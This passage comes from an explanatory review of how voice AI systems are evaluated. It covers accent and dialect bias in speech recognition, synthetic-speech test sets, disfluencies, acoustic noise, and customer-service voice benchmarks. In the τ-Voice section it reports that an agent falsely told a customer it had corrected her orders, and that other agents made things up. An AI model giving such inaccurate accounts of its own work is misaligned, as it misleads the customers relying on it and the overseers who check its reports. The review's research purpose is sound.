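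Models usually do better on synthetic speech, but not always. When Tuncer and colleagues repeated the experiment with six recognisers on VoxForge, another collection of volunteers' recordings, the synthetic speech was harder than the human speech. Chatterbox's stock voice gave a tau of 0.73 and an average error of 4.5 points. The paper also cites a study in which a TTS version of a multilingual test gave unreliable rankings of three recognisers, even in languages with plenty of data. TTS trained mostly on adults is also a poor substitute for recordings of children. In another study the paper cites, errors rose almost sixfold from synthetic to real children's speech.

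Tests on synthetic speech could in principle get the overall level of scores right but the ranking of models wrong, if the errors for different models cancelled out. None of these studies found a clear example.

Rankings of models on synthetic speech are most reliable when the models' scores are far apart and none of the models has trained on the voice used in the test. The scores themselves can't be trusted without some human recordings to check them against. Tuncer and colleagues recommend collecting a small sample of recordings from the intended users, cloning those speakers' voices, and using the sample to decide whether to add the effects of the recording channel to the synthetic speech. They have not yet worked out how small the sample can be.

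## How do accent and manner of speaking change the result?

A speaker's accent can make an answer worse, most often because the system misrecognizes words. The system may also recognize every word correctly but give less useful advice, or it may mistake accented English for another language. Misrecognized words have been studied the longest because automatic transcription is much older than spoken conversation with language models.

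### Black and white speakers in 2020

*Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (Koenecke, Nam and colleagues, 2020) tested commercial recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recorded interviews with 73 Black and 42 white speakers. The Black speakers came from Washington, DC; Rochester, New York; and Princeville, a rural community in North Carolina. The white speakers came from two places in California. The researchers took 2,141 clips from each group, averaging 17 seconds, and matched them by clip length and the speaker's age and gender.

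The five recognisers had an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's was the most accurate, with WERs of 27% and 15%, and Apple's was the least accurate, with 45% and 23%. Black men had the highest error rate (41%), followed by Black women (30%), white men (21%) and white women (17%). The gap was even wider in the share of clips whose transcripts were useless, meaning they had a WER above 50%. This share was 23% for Black speakers and 1.6% for white speakers.

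Many of the Black speakers used African American English, a dialect with its own rules of pronunciation and grammar. To see whether the dialect accounted for the errors, a linguist counted its features in 150 clips and divided by the number of words to get a density. "Well at that time it was Carolina Enterprise, but it done changed name" has five features in 13 words, including "done" and the missing final consonant in "at", for a density of 0.38. The average density was 0.19 in Princeville, 0.088 in Washington and 0.047 in Rochester. The median error rates followed the same order, at 38%, 31% and 20%. Rochester's median was only slightly higher than the 18% and 15% at the two Californian sites.

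Dialects differ in wording as well as sound, so Koenecke and colleagues looked for short phrases that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said, such as "and then a lot of the". They found 206 matches. Microsoft's recogniser had a word error rate (WER) of 13% when the speaker was Black and 7% when the speaker was white, and Apple's had 28% and 12%. Since the words were identical, the difference must lie in the audio. They concluded that the recognisers had probably been trained on too little speech from Black Americans.

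### Dialect or cassette tape?

However, the recordings also differed in format, with the 2004 Princeville interviews on cassette and those from the other sites recorded digitally. Koenecke and colleagues thought this was unlikely to affect their main results, but Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, found that it probably mattered a good deal in Princeville. In their tests, Whisper's WER was 56% on the Princeville interviews and 29% on 316 utterances by Black residents of the same town, taken from a documentary film with professional sound.

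This comparison isn't matched, because the people and topics differ, and film-makers tend to keep the clearest speakers. Li and colleagues also found that language models trained on the other sites' transcripts had more trouble predicting the Princeville text, so the dialect there is distinctive even in writing. Tape recording can't explain the error rate in Washington, where the recordings were digital and the median was still well above the Californian ones. The racial gap is real, but some of the 16-point average difference is probably due to tape recording.

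*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026) later examined how two features of the dialect contribute to recognition errors, using 10,036 utterances by 223 speakers. One is dropping a consonant at the end of a word, as in "tes'" for "test". The other is omitting "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Across five recognisers, dropping the consonant mostly caused errors in that word, whereas omitting the verb did more to raise the error rate of the whole utterance. When both occurred together, their effects added up without noticeably amplifying each other.

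So grammar matters as well as pronunciation. Koenecke and colleagues had found a hint of this when they measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of words that are plausible at each point according to a language model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, had a perplexity of 305 for "he a pastor" and 67 for "he's a pastor". A recogniser that relies on similar predictions is likely to add the verb that the speaker left out. WER counts that as an error even though the meaning is the same, so part of the effect may be harmless to someone who only wants an answer.

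Mojarad and Tang also compared smaller and larger versions of the same recognisers. The larger or better-trained versions made fewer errors overall, but the extra errors from the two features did not consistently decrease.

### Has the gap closed?

Recognisers have improved a great deal since 2020. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) examined whether accented speakers had caught up, using 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025. They tested these on eight sets of recordings, most of them of people reading prepared sentences in English as a first or second language. For each set, they took the accent with the highest average WER and subtracted the WER for mainstream US English. In a set from the British Isles, they subtracted the WER for southern British English instead.

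The average gap ranged from 9 percentage points for Irish English to 26 for Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over the period in only two of the eight sets. In one of those, the recogniser that did best on Vietnamese-accented speech still did 10 points worse on it than on US speech. In the other, the gap grew again with the most recent releases.

Changing recognisers can also reduce accuracy more for accented speakers. On one set of short sentences, the WER for speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language, was 65 points higher with Meta's MMS than with the version of Whisper that preceded it in the series. The increase for US speakers was far smaller, so a developer who tested the new system only on them could easily have missed the problem. Such testing is normal, as only 12 of the 61 English benchmark results that the recognisers' developers had published came from datasets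 that take accent diversity into account.

Picking the worst of up to 22 accents exaggerates these gaps if a few speakers happen to be hard to understand. The 16 systems also come from different organisations with different aims (MMS was built to cover more than a thousand languages), so together they don't trace the development of one product. Still, the results rule out steady progress that a developer could simply wait for.

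Transcription errors also affect software that relies on the transcript. Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) studied software that grades how well tutors talk to their students. With human transcripts, Black tutors scored higher than white tutors, but with machine transcripts this advantage disappeared. Retraining the recogniser on Black speakers' voices reduced the problem but did not remove it. Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues (2021), in *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive*, found that recognition errors left African American users feeling like outsiders.

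### Accents and spoken questions

*VoiceBench*, by Chen and colleagues, uses two sets of speech to measure how accent affects an assistant's answers. The first is the recorded questions of SD-QA, whose speakers come from Australia, Britain, Ireland, Kenya, New Zealand, Nigeria, the Philippines, South Africa, the United States, and northern and southern India. The second is a different set of requests, read by text-to-speech software from Google and MeloTTS in Australian, British, American and Indian accents.

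Each system did about equally well on the Australian, British and American recordings, and noticeably worse on the Indian and Philippine ones. VITA, which had also gained the most from synthetic speech, varied the most across accents. The synthetic accents produced the same pattern, with smaller losses.

Chen and colleagues suspect that the synthetic accents were too close to standard English. That is likely, but their two tests also used different questions and scoring, and the microphone and the room affect real recordings. Using the same questions and scoring in both tests would at least rule out those two explanations.

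### Why a synthetic accent is easier

Text-to-speech software learns how words sound from its training recordings. If few of those recordings come from the Philippines, the software will tend to use the most common pronunciation of a word rather than a Filipino one. Voice cloning has a similar problem. A short sample of someone's speech is enough to copy the pitch and timbre of their voice, but it contains only some of their vowels and consonants and little of their rhythm. The software fills in the rest from its training recordings. The script is also usually in standard English, which removes any differences in grammar.

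A listening test in Mandarin supports this account. In *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared speakers with their voice clones. Listeners found that clones resembled the original speakers less when those speakers had heavy accents than when they had standard ones. The clones were also easier to understand than the originals, and this improvement was larger for the accented speakers. An automatic measure of speaker similarity did not detect the difference between the two groups, so a developer relying on such a measure could wrongly believe that a clone had kept the speaker's accent.

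*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) is more reassuring. Its researchers recorded an American, a British and an Indian speaker, cloned their voices and had the clones read 400 test questions. The models' biases closely matched those with ordinary TTS voices, which the researchers take as a sign that the results would hold for real speakers. But the clones are also synthetic. If both kinds of voice lose part of the accent in the same way, the results will match even though the test is too easy. The same doubt applies to the accented callers in *τ-Voice*.

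### Worse advice for the same words?

A model that takes in audio directly could treat speakers differently even when it has understood them. To test for this, Bokkahalli Satish, Minixhofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Voice Behind the Words*, wrote 40 questions of the kind people ask an assistant, on matters such as negotiating a raise, renting a flat or reporting a safety problem. They made synthetic voices by cloning a man's and a woman's voice for each of six accents: Chinese, Eastern European, Indian, Latin American, mainstream US and southern British. Each voice asked each question twice, once fluently and once with hesitations, which made 960 clips. Three end-to-end models answered every clip, giving 2,880 answers.

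The researchers used Gemini 3 Flash as a judge model and gave it only the text of each question and answer, which didn't identify the speaker. It scored each answer by itself from 1 to 5 (pointwise scoring), compared answers to the same question asked in two accents (pairwise scoring), and picked the best and worst answers from sets of six. In pairwise scoring, it judged each pair twice, in opposite orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when the two verdicts conflicted. Separately, 18 people picked the most and least helpful answers from sets of four.

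The Eastern European voices had the worst results, but how clear this was depended on the method. The number of ties below is calculated from the published win rate.

| Method | Judge | Helpfulness of answers to Eastern European voices |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise, 1 to 5 | AI | No significant effect of accent (p = 0.33) |
| Pairwise | AI | 142 wins, 192 losses, 116 ties |
| Best and worst of six | AI | Worst in 52 of 238 sets; not significantly below US English |
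| Best and worst of four | 18 people | Significantly below US English |

Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues report that answers to Eastern European voices won 31.6% of pairwise comparisons, which looks worse than it is because ties count as nothing. With ties counted as half a win, the rate is 44.4%. They also calculate that a split as uneven as 142 wins to 192 losses would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. That calculation treats the comparisons as independent, but the 334 decided comparisons rest on only 90 answers to Eastern European voices. Each of these was compared with answers to the five other accents, so one poor answer could lose five times, and the true probability is probably higher.

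The result from human raters is more convincing. Based on scores fitted to their choices, a rater would prefer the answer to a US voice over the answer to an Eastern European one about 64% of the time. Answers to Chinese-accented voices also did significantly worse than answers to US ones.

The models were polite to everyone, and 88% of the comparisons for respectfulness were ties, but their advice was not equally helpful. On a five-point scale for helpfulness, answers to the woman with the Eastern European accent averaged 3.15, and answers to the southern British woman averaged 3.62. The first woman received answers rated 1 or 2 to 41.7% of her questions, compared with 25.0% for the second. Across all speakers, answers with these low ratings had a median length of 269 characters, compared with 517 for those rated 4 or 5, and the judge usually criticised them for being too general to act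 on. The paper gives no separate result for the questions with hesitations.

### Had the models heard the words?

These differences count as a harm separate from mishearing only if the models understood all the speakers equally well. Bokkahalli Satish and colleagues checked this by asking the models to transcribe some of the clips. OmniVinci and Qwen3-Omni had a WER below 10% for every accent. The third model, LFM2-Audio, had a WER of 15% for southern British speech and 57% for Eastern European speech, partly because it sometimes answered the question instead of transcribing it. LFM2-Audio also had by far the clearest accent gap in helpfulness, 0.59 points between southern British and Eastern European voices, and mishearing could explain much of it. For Qwen3-Omni, the best of the three, the gap between the highest- and lowest-scoring accents was 0.14 points, and only four of its 960 answers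 received a low rating.

The transcription check also suggests that the accents were faint. A small version of Whisper had a WER between 10.8% and 11.5% on all six accents, whereas the differences between accents are usually much larger in recordings of real speakers. When the researchers asked the three models to name the accent in 180 clips, the answer was US English 171 times. Real accents might have a stronger effect on the advice, or they might mainly cause more mishearing.

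Each combination of accent and gender also had only one voice. The Eastern European woman may have received poorer answers because of her accent, but the cause could equally be something else about her voice or its clone. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate these. For instance, human raters liked the answers to Indian voices best, which is odd because Indian accents were among the hardest in *VoiceBench*. Testing several speakers per accent would help to separate the effect of accent from that of the individual voice.

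The result also depends on what is measured. *From Seeing it to Experiencing it* (Bokkahalli Satish, Teleki and colleagues, 2026) gave the same three models the fluent versions of the same clips, but measured how closely the text of each answer matched the topic of the question. An answer can score well on this measure while saying little. LFM2-Audio scored higher for the Eastern European woman (0.77) than for the Eastern European man (0.65), even though her answers were 18 words shorter on average.

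The evidence that models give worse advice even when they have understood the speaker is therefore suggestive at best. Real recordings provide firmer evidence that an accent can change a model's answer. *VIBE* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) used recordings of 406 people, who between them had six first languages. They all read the same paragraph, which asks someone to fetch peas, cheese and a toy frog from a shop. Twelve models received each recording and carried out five tasks, such as suggesting hobbies for the speaker or assessing the speaker as a job candidate.

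Another language model then sorted the answers into categories, and the researchers measured how much the mix of categories varied with the speaker's first language. For one group g, the distance from the average is

distance = ½ × Σ |P_g(v) − P̄(v)|

where P_g(v) is the share of the group's answers in category v, and P̄(v) is the average share across all groups. Lin and colleagues average this over the groups and rescale it so that 0 means identical answers for everyone and 100 means that no two groups have any answers in common. As an illustration, suppose there were two groups and two possible hobbies. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were told to take up cooking, and the rest hiking, the score would be 20.

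For accent, the models averaged 12.3 on hobbies and 2.3 on job candidates. The highest score was 22.5, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on hobbies. Small groups always differ somewhat by chance, so the researchers shuffled the speakers between groups thousands of times to see how large the differences would be by chance alone. The real differences were significantly larger in 19 of the 60 combinations of model and task.

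However, these tasks encourage the model to guess. The hobby prompt includes an instruction to use the "implicit context from the audio", and a shopping list has little context apart from the voice. People seldom ask an assistant to guess in this way. A different suggestion also isn't necessarily worse, and misheard words may account for some of the variation. The low score for job candidates doesn't prove the models are fair, since most of them rated nearly everyone as average for both competence and pay.

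### When the model doesn't recognise English

A multilingual model also has to identify the language being spoken. An accent carries over sounds and rhythms from the speaker's first language, so the model may mistake accented English for another language and then reply in the wrong language or ask the speaker to switch languages.

In *From Seeing it to Experiencing it*, some participants talked with an AI, either in their own voice or with software that gave them someone else's, and others listened to recorded conversations. In some conversations, a speaker asked a question in accented English and the model told them to repeat it in English. One participant called this "very rude" and said the model could have responded to its best guess at the question and asked for clarification. Another had understood the speaker without difficulty and pointed out that such a response could be dangerous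 if someone were trying to report a problem.

The researchers picked these replies by hand as potentially concerning, so the study can't show how often they occur. Wrong-language replies also occur in live use on *Voice Showdown*. They should be counted separately, because an overall score can hide them. For example, a judge that checks only the facts might pass a correct answer in Spanish even if the user speaks English and can't understand it.

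### Age, pitch, volume and speed

Speakers with the same accent still differ in other ways. Chen and colleagues varied four of these on 199 requests. They changed pitch, volume and speed with Google's TTS, and varied age by using CosyVoice to clone the voices of one man and one woman from each age group between 20 and 80.

The answers stayed about as good across a wide range and got worse once the change passed a certain point, so a test at one or two moderate settings could show no effect and miss the point at which a system fails. Speed had the largest effect, and the answers were clearly worse for very fast speech. Volume mattered only when the speech was extremely quiet. Age and pitch made little difference except to VITA, which did worse on high-pitched voices. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* also found that speed affected models more than volume did.

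Qwen2-Audio and DiVA responded very similarly to these changes. They use different language models but the same version of Whisper as their speech encoder, so Chen and colleagues infer that the encoder largely determines how well a system copes with different voices.

The results for age are the least certain. Each age group has only two speakers, and if cloning weakens an accent, it may also smooth out the hoarseness or unsteady rhythm of an old voice. Metzger and colleagues cite earlier studies in which recognisers did worse for children and elderly people, but *VoiceBench* has no speakers under 20. The results for speed have a similar limitation. Software can shorten every sound by the same proportion, but people who talk fast also run words together and drop syllables.

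### Slips and second thoughts

People also make mistakes as they speak. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o insert seven kinds of error into the 199 requests, then used Google's TTS to read the altered requests aloud. The table gives the average relative loss in answer quality across six systems, and the smallest and largest loss for any one system. Negative values are slight gains.

| Error | Example | Average loss | Range |
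|---|---|---|---|
| Mispronunciation | What's the placebo phenomemon? | 20.34% | 14.5% to 33.6% |
| Self-correction | What's the nocebo... I mean, the placebo phenomenon? | 12.55% | 2.8% to 24.6% |
| Interjection | Well, what's the placebo phenomenon? | 9.97% | 1.8% to 27.9% |
| Filled pause | What's, uh, the placebo phenomenon? | 9.95% | 0.6% to 25.1% |
| Repetition | What's the the the placebo phenomenon? | 9.30% | −0.5% to 25.5% |
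| False start | I was thinking... What's the placebo phenomenon? | 3.26% | −0.8% to 10.1% |
| Grammar error | What's the placebo phenomenon is? | 2.68% | 1.1% to 4.7% |

VITA had the largest loss in every row, which raises the averages. The other five systems averaged losses of about 10% on self-corrections and 18% on mispronunciations.

The example of self-correction shows how a system can transcribe every word correctly and still answer the wrong question. A placebo effect is an improvement that comes from expecting a treatment to help, while a nocebo effect is a worsening that comes from expecting harm. The speaker says "nocebo", then uses "I mean" to replace it, so the request is only about placebos. A perfect transcript contains both terms, and the language model has to work out which one to discard. If it explains the nocebo effect, the explanation may be accurate, but it answers a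 question that the speaker has withdrawn. A better recogniser would not prevent this error, because the WER is already zero.

A mispronunciation usually causes problems earlier, during speech recognition. If the recogniser transcribes "phenomemon" as "phenomenon", nothing is lost, but problems arise if it writes a different real word. Chen and colleagues suggest that grammar errors do so little harm because the written text used to train language models contains many of them but few misheard words.

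Word error rate (WER) only loosely predicts how much answer quality drops. Chen and colleagues plotted the quality of the pipeline's answers against its WER under many kinds of distortion. At a WER of about 50%, average quality varied by as much as 1.5 points on the five-point scale.

Software wrote and spoke these errors, so they may be harder or easier than real ones. People correcting a slip often break off sharply and stress the new word, which helps a listener, and TTS may flatten that cue. But people also make several slips in one sentence, or change their minds some time after the original request, as the speakers in *Audio MultiChallenge* did.

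## What do noise, rooms, microphones and phone lines do?

Noise and echoes in the room mix with a spoken request, and then the microphone and the phone line alter it further. Word error rates rise steeply when the speaker is across a noisy room. Researchers know much less about how many of those errors lead to wrong answers, or how much the choice of device matters.

### What happens to the sound

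If a tap is running while someone speaks, the microphone picks up the sum of the two sounds. Engineers call the sound of the tap additive noise. It hides the voice wherever it is much stronger, and weak consonants such as "f" and "th" disappear first.

Background speech is also additive noise, but a model can recognise its words correctly and treat them as part of the user's request. A voice on the television, for example, has similar frequencies and rhythm to the user's voice.

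Reverberation is the speaker's own voice reaching the microphone late, after reflecting off surfaces in the room. Speaking louder doesn't help, because the reflections get louder too. To simulate reverberation, engineers start with the room's impulse response, which is what a microphone would pick up after a single sharp click: the click itself, then separate reflections from nearby surfaces, then a fading tail. Software then treats speech as a rapid series of clicks of different strengths, gives each one its own reflections and tail, and adds everything together. This operation is called convolution.

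Saini, Bezzam and colleagues (2026), in *FFASR*, write the recording as a sum, with an asterisk for convolution:

recording = h₀ * speech + h₁ * noise₁ + h₂ * noise₂ + d

Each h is an impulse response. The speaker and the noise sources have different ones because they are in different parts of the room. The last term, d, is the faint hiss of the device's electronics.

Microphones also pick up some frequencies better than others, a property called frequency response. The small microphones in phones and smart speakers lose the lowest frequencies. Clipping is more damaging because it cuts off the peaks of the signal and adds frequencies that the voice never contained.

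Traditional phone lines carry a narrow range of frequencies, which is one reason people say "F for Freddie" when they spell a name. Digital calls travel in small packets, and the network tends to lose several close together. In *τ-Voice*, Ray and colleagues imitate this with a line that switches between a good state, which loses nothing, and a bad state, which loses 20% of packets. To lose 2% overall, the line has to spend about a tenth of the time in the bad state. Each loss removes 150 milliseconds of audio, which is enough to erase a spoken letter.

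### Mixing noise to a chosen level

To test a model at a particular signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), researchers take a clean recording and a noise recording, multiply the noise by a factor g, and add the two. The factor is

g = √( speech power / (noise power × 10^(SNR/10)) )

Suppose the speech has an average power of 0.04 and the noise 0.01, in the same arbitrary units. The speech is four times as powerful, so simply adding the recordings would give an SNR of 6 dB. For 15 dB, the level of the background noise in *τ-Voice*, the speech has to be 31.6 times as powerful:

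g = √( 0.04 / (0.01 × 31.6) ) = 0.36

The software therefore reduces the noise to 36% of its original amplitude before adding it.

The measured signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) depends on which part of the recording counts as speech. If half the clip is silence, averaging over the whole clip halves the speech power and lowers the SNR by 3 dB, although the audio is the same. Saini and colleagues avoid this by measuring only while the person is talking. They also measure after simulating the room, because echoes change the strength of both the voice and the noise. Two studies that both report an SNR of 10 dB may therefore have tested different amounts of noise.

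### White noise is not a café

In *VoiceBench*, Chen and colleagues tested how four distortions of increasing strength affected voice assistants' answers. They took 199 synthetic requests and added white noise, simulated larger and larger rooms, stored each sample with fewer bits, or clipped the wave at lower and lower levels. The systems with Whisper encoders all responded in much the same way, as they had to changes of voice. Even mild reverberation made many answers from VITA, which has a different encoder, close to unintelligible. Overall, these distortions reduced answer quality more than changes in the speaker's age, pitch, volume or speed did.

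That comparison depends on how strong the researchers made each distortion, since there is no common scale for a bigger room and a higher voice. The distortions also only roughly imitate real conditions. Echoes depend on a room's furniture and wall coverings as well as its size. In one office that Saini and colleagues used, echoes took about 0.9 seconds to fade with bare brick walls, 0.6 seconds with furniture and 0.3 seconds with sound-absorbing panels.

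Using fewer bits per sample is an even rougher stand-in for a phone call. A 16-bit sample can take 65,536 values, an 8-bit sample 256, and a 4-bit sample only 16, so fewer bits mean coarser rounding. The telephone standard G.711 also uses 8 bits, but it spaces the values more closely for quiet sounds, where rounding does the most harm. A model that fails on evenly spaced 8-bit audio might therefore cope well with a phone call.

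White noise is a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency. In audio sampled 16,000 times a second, which can carry frequencies up to 8,000 hertz, three quarters of the noise's power is above 2,000 hertz. Most of the energy in consonants is also above 2,000 hertz, while most of the power in café chatter is below it. White noise therefore masks consonants more than café chatter does at the same SNR.

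A café is harder than white noise in other ways. Its noise changes from moment to moment, so software can't easily estimate and subtract it. The room adds echoes, cups clatter, and people at the next table may say something that sounds like a request. A model's score in white noise could be higher or lower than its score in a real café, and the test can't show whether the model would answer the wrong person.

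Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used more realistic noise in *WildSpeech-Bench*. They selected 1,000 questions from real ChatGPT conversations, favouring ones people might ask aloud, and had text-to-speech software read them in voices ranging from a child's to an elderly person's. Two native speakers recorded another 100 questions that depend on features such as stress, pauses or stuttering. The models replied in speech, Whisper transcribed each reply three times, and GPT-4o mini scored each transcript from 1 to 10. Even without the noise, the best model averaged only 6.29.

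One noisy version had three randomly chosen clips of people reading audiobooks mixed in. The other had sounds such as rain, barking dogs, vacuum cleaners, coughs and car horns. Both reduced the models' scores, and the background voices reduced them more.

This fits the idea that words are especially distracting, but there are two other possible explanations. A bark or a car horn covers only part of a question, whereas three people reading aloud cover nearly all of it. The voices may also have been louder, which can't be ruled out because the paper's description of the mixing gives no SNR. A fairer test would compare the voices with the same voices played backwards at the same level, which would keep the frequencies and most of the rhythm but remove the words.

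### Across the room

In near-field speech, such as talking into a headset, the voice is much stronger than its echoes. In far-field speech, such as talking to a smart speaker several metres away, the voice is weaker and the microphone picks up more sound from the room. Far-field conversation is still hard to transcribe, even for good recognisers, and Microsoft Research's *Distant conversational speech recognition* (2025) put their error rates above 20%.

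The Far-Field ASR (automatic speech recognition) Leaderboard, which Treble Technologies and Hugging Face launched in June 2026, compares recognisers on this kind of speech. According to Treble Technologies' *ASR leaderboard*, developers submit a recogniser, which then runs on a hidden set of recordings.

Saini and colleagues describe how they made the recordings. Fifteen people, 13 of them non-native speakers of English, read sentences in a chamber without echoes. After discarding clips with mistakes or defects, the researchers had 889 left. They simulated how these would sound in 14 furnished rooms, including living rooms, classrooms and restaurants, with up to two sources of noise. The speaker was about four metres from the microphone on average. These are the word error rates (WER) of the 15 leading recognisers:

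| Condition | Average WER | Best recogniser | Worst recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near-field, no noise or echo | 4.4% | 3.8% | 5.4% |
| In a room, SNR of 14 dB or more | 10.1% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| In a room, SNR of 8 to 12 dB | 20.5% | 13.9% | 29.5% |
| In a room, SNR of −2 to 6 dB | 41.3% | 28.4% | 57.0% |

The recognisers had similar error rates on clean speech, but in the noisiest rooms the worst made twice as many errors as the best. Those that their developers had shrunk to run faster tended to lose the most accuracy. Outside the leading 15, the two smallest versions of Whisper had error rates of 117% and 137% in the noisiest condition, mainly because they invented sentences or repeated phrases when there was only noise to transcribe. A voice assistant that did this could answer a request nobody had made.

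Saini and colleagues designed each condition to change a single acoustic factor, but the table doesn't separate noise from reverberation. The step from the first row to the second adds the room, the distance and the noise together. They sorted the other recordings by the SNR the simulation produced. A speaker far from the microphone is quieter, so the noisiest group probably contains more distant speakers, whose voices are also more blurred by echoes. Some of the rise from 10.1% to 41.3% may therefore be due to distance rather than noise.

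When the simulated speaker walked around, the WER rose by a further 1.3 points at high SNR, 2.7 at medium and 2.2 at low. These differences are small but consistent across recognisers. The researchers had expected movement to raise the WER most at low SNR. They suggest that noise already causes so many errors there that they hide the effect of movement.

To check the simulation, the researchers measured real impulse responses in the office with the three wall treatments. The leading recognisers had similar average WERs, 29.0% with the measured responses and 27.7% with the simulated ones, but for some weaker recognisers the difference was as large as 12.7 points. Treble sells the simulation software and employs most of the researchers, so it has an interest in showing that simulation can replace measurement. The check also covers only one office, and a restaurant may be harder to simulate.

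### Phones, laptops and headsets

The leaderboard simulates one device throughout, so it can't show whether a headset works better than a laptop. It passes every room recording through the same filter, which removes sound below 70 hertz, and then adds a similar amount of electronic hiss. Using one device makes recognisers easier to compare. But real devices differ in more than their microphones. Many also suppress noise, cancel echoes and adjust the volume before the audio reaches the model, and these steps can remove parts of the speech.

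Recordings that people make on their own devices, such as those in *VoiceBench* and *Do What I Say*, don't isolate the effect of the device, because the voice and the room change with it.

Meeting recordings come closer to everyday conditions. Vinnikov, Ivry and colleagues (2024) released recordings of 280 English meetings in 30 rooms, each with four to eight people, for the NOTSOFAR competition. Recognisers had to work out who said what from the audio of a distant device. The competition tests real rooms and overlapping speech, but it scores only the transcript and the speaker labels. To isolate the effect of the device, researchers would need to put a phone, a laptop, a headset and a smart speaker in the same room, record one person on all of them at once, and give each recording to the same assistant.

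They would also need to score the answers, because a recogniser's WER doesn't show which words it got wrong. Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, tested recognisers on 300 recordings of people saying things like file paths, phone numbers and email addresses at work. Whisper and Nvidia's Parakeet both had a WER of about 10%, but Whisper transcribed 87% of these values correctly and Parakeet only 79%. The Far-Field ASR Leaderboard doesn't score answers, and it excludes systems available only through a company's servers, including many of the best-known voice assistants.

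### Customer service on a bad line

*τ-Voice* takes its 278 customer-service tasks from an earlier text benchmark. Of these, 114 are for a shop, 114 for a telecoms company and 50 for an airline. To succeed, an agent must leave the company's database in the correct state and tell the simulated customer what they needed to know.

Ray and colleagues tested agents from Google, OpenAI and xAI, released between December 2025 and February 2026. In the clean condition, the customer has one of two American voices, there is no background noise, and nobody interrupts the agent. The realistic condition changes three things:

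- **Noise:** There is chatter, television or traffic in the background, with a sudden sound such as a siren or a barking dog about once a minute. Some audio goes missing, and a fifth of the customer's utterances are muffled, as if the customer had turned away from the phone.
- **Accents:** The customer has one of five other voices. Four have Bengali, Sichuanese, French or Marathi accents, and the fifth is an American woman in her eighties.
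- **Turn-taking:** The customer interrupts, coughs, says "mm-hmm" and occasionally talks to someone else.

The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in the clean and the realistic condition. The average weights each company equally.

| Tasks | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shop | 45% → 30% | 71% → 45% | 48% → 39% |
| Airline | 28% → 30% | 48% → 40% | 46% → 36% |
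| Telecoms | 20% → 18% | 28% → 21% | 58% → 40% |
| Average | 31% → 26% | 49% → 35% | 51% → 38% |

Ray and colleagues call Google's agent the most robust because its average score fell by 17% of its original value, compared with 24% to 28% for the other two. But its score on the telecoms tasks could not fall far, because it completed only a fifth of them even in the clean condition. On the shop tasks, where it did better, it lost a third of its score, while xAI's agent lost a fifth.

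Given the same tasks as text, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5 completed 85%, and its older model GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason before answering, completed 54%. Much of the gap between voice agents and the best text models thus exists without added noise or accents. Some of it may have little to do with sound, since GPT-5 can think for as long as it needs and a voice agent has to reply within a second or two.

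The phone line could also account for some of that gap. Both the clean and realistic conditions use G.711 compression, so the drop between them doesn't include the effect of the narrow bandwidth. Measuring that effect would require a third condition with full-quality audio.

### Why calls fail

In one shop task, a customer called Mei Patel wants to exchange a 1,000-piece jigsaw for an easier one and correct her address. She doesn't remember her email address. In a call with street noise in the background, Google's agent looked up "pat.doe@example.com", an email address she had never mentioned. It then asked her to spell her name, heard the letters correctly and found her account. It corrected the address in her profile but not on her two orders, although it told her it had corrected those too. It never exchanged the jigsaw, so it made only one of the four changes the task required.

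The agent understood her well enough to help her, so better speech recognition alone would not have prevented this failure. To see how common such failures are, two people reviewed 48 failed calls on tasks that most of the agents had completed in the clean condition but not in the realistic one. They blamed the agent for 43 of the failures. In 16 of these, the first serious error was a wrong transcription, and in another 16 it was a reasoning mistake, such as changing the wrong item. In six the agent made something up, in four it failed to detect speech or went silent, and in one it ran out of time.

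Wrong transcriptions most often happened while the agent was checking the customer's identity. Ray and colleagues had told the agents to ask customers to spell their names, but the agents sometimes got the letters wrong or put them together incorrectly. If the identity check fails, the agent can't open the account or do the rest of the task. A few wrong letters can therefore make a whole call fail while barely affecting the average WER.

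The realistic condition also made the agents' turn-taking worse. Google's agent responded to 96% of the customer's turns in clean calls and 81% in realistic ones. xAI's agent interrupted more often, rising from 44 to 84 interruptions per 100 customer turns. OpenAI's agent answered every turn and rarely interrupted, but it also reacted to nearly all sounds that needed no response. It carried on speaking after only 2% of the customer's "mm-hmms" and ignored only 5% of coughs and similar sounds.

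### Noise, accents or interruptions?

Ray and colleagues also added, one at a time, noise, accents and turn-taking to the clean shop calls. The table shows how many of the 114 tasks each agent completed, calculated from the published percentages.

| Condition | Google | OpenAI | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 51 (45%) | 81 (71%) | 55 (48%) |
| Noise only | 46 (40%) | 76 (67%) | 53 (46%) |
| Accents only | 50 (44%) | 68 (60%) | 34 (30%) |
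| Turn-taking only | 38 (33%) | 65 (57%) | 59 (52%) |
| Realistic (all three) | 34 (30%) | 51 (45%) | 44 (39%) |

Accents lowered the score of xAI's agent by 18 percentage points and that of Google's by only one. Noise lowered every score slightly. Turn-taking was the most harmful change for Google's and OpenAI's agents, but xAI's agent completed four more tasks with it than without it.

With only 114 tasks, some of these differences could be luck. If an agent's chance of completing a task is p, the standard error of its score is

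standard error = √( p(1 − p) / 114 )

For xAI's agent this is 4.7 points in the clean condition and 4.3 with accents. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(4.7² + 4.3²) = 6.3 points

Chance alone would produce a difference of more than about 12 points only 5% of the time, so the 18-point drop is statistically significant. It remains significant after correcting for the nine comparisons between a single factor and the clean condition.

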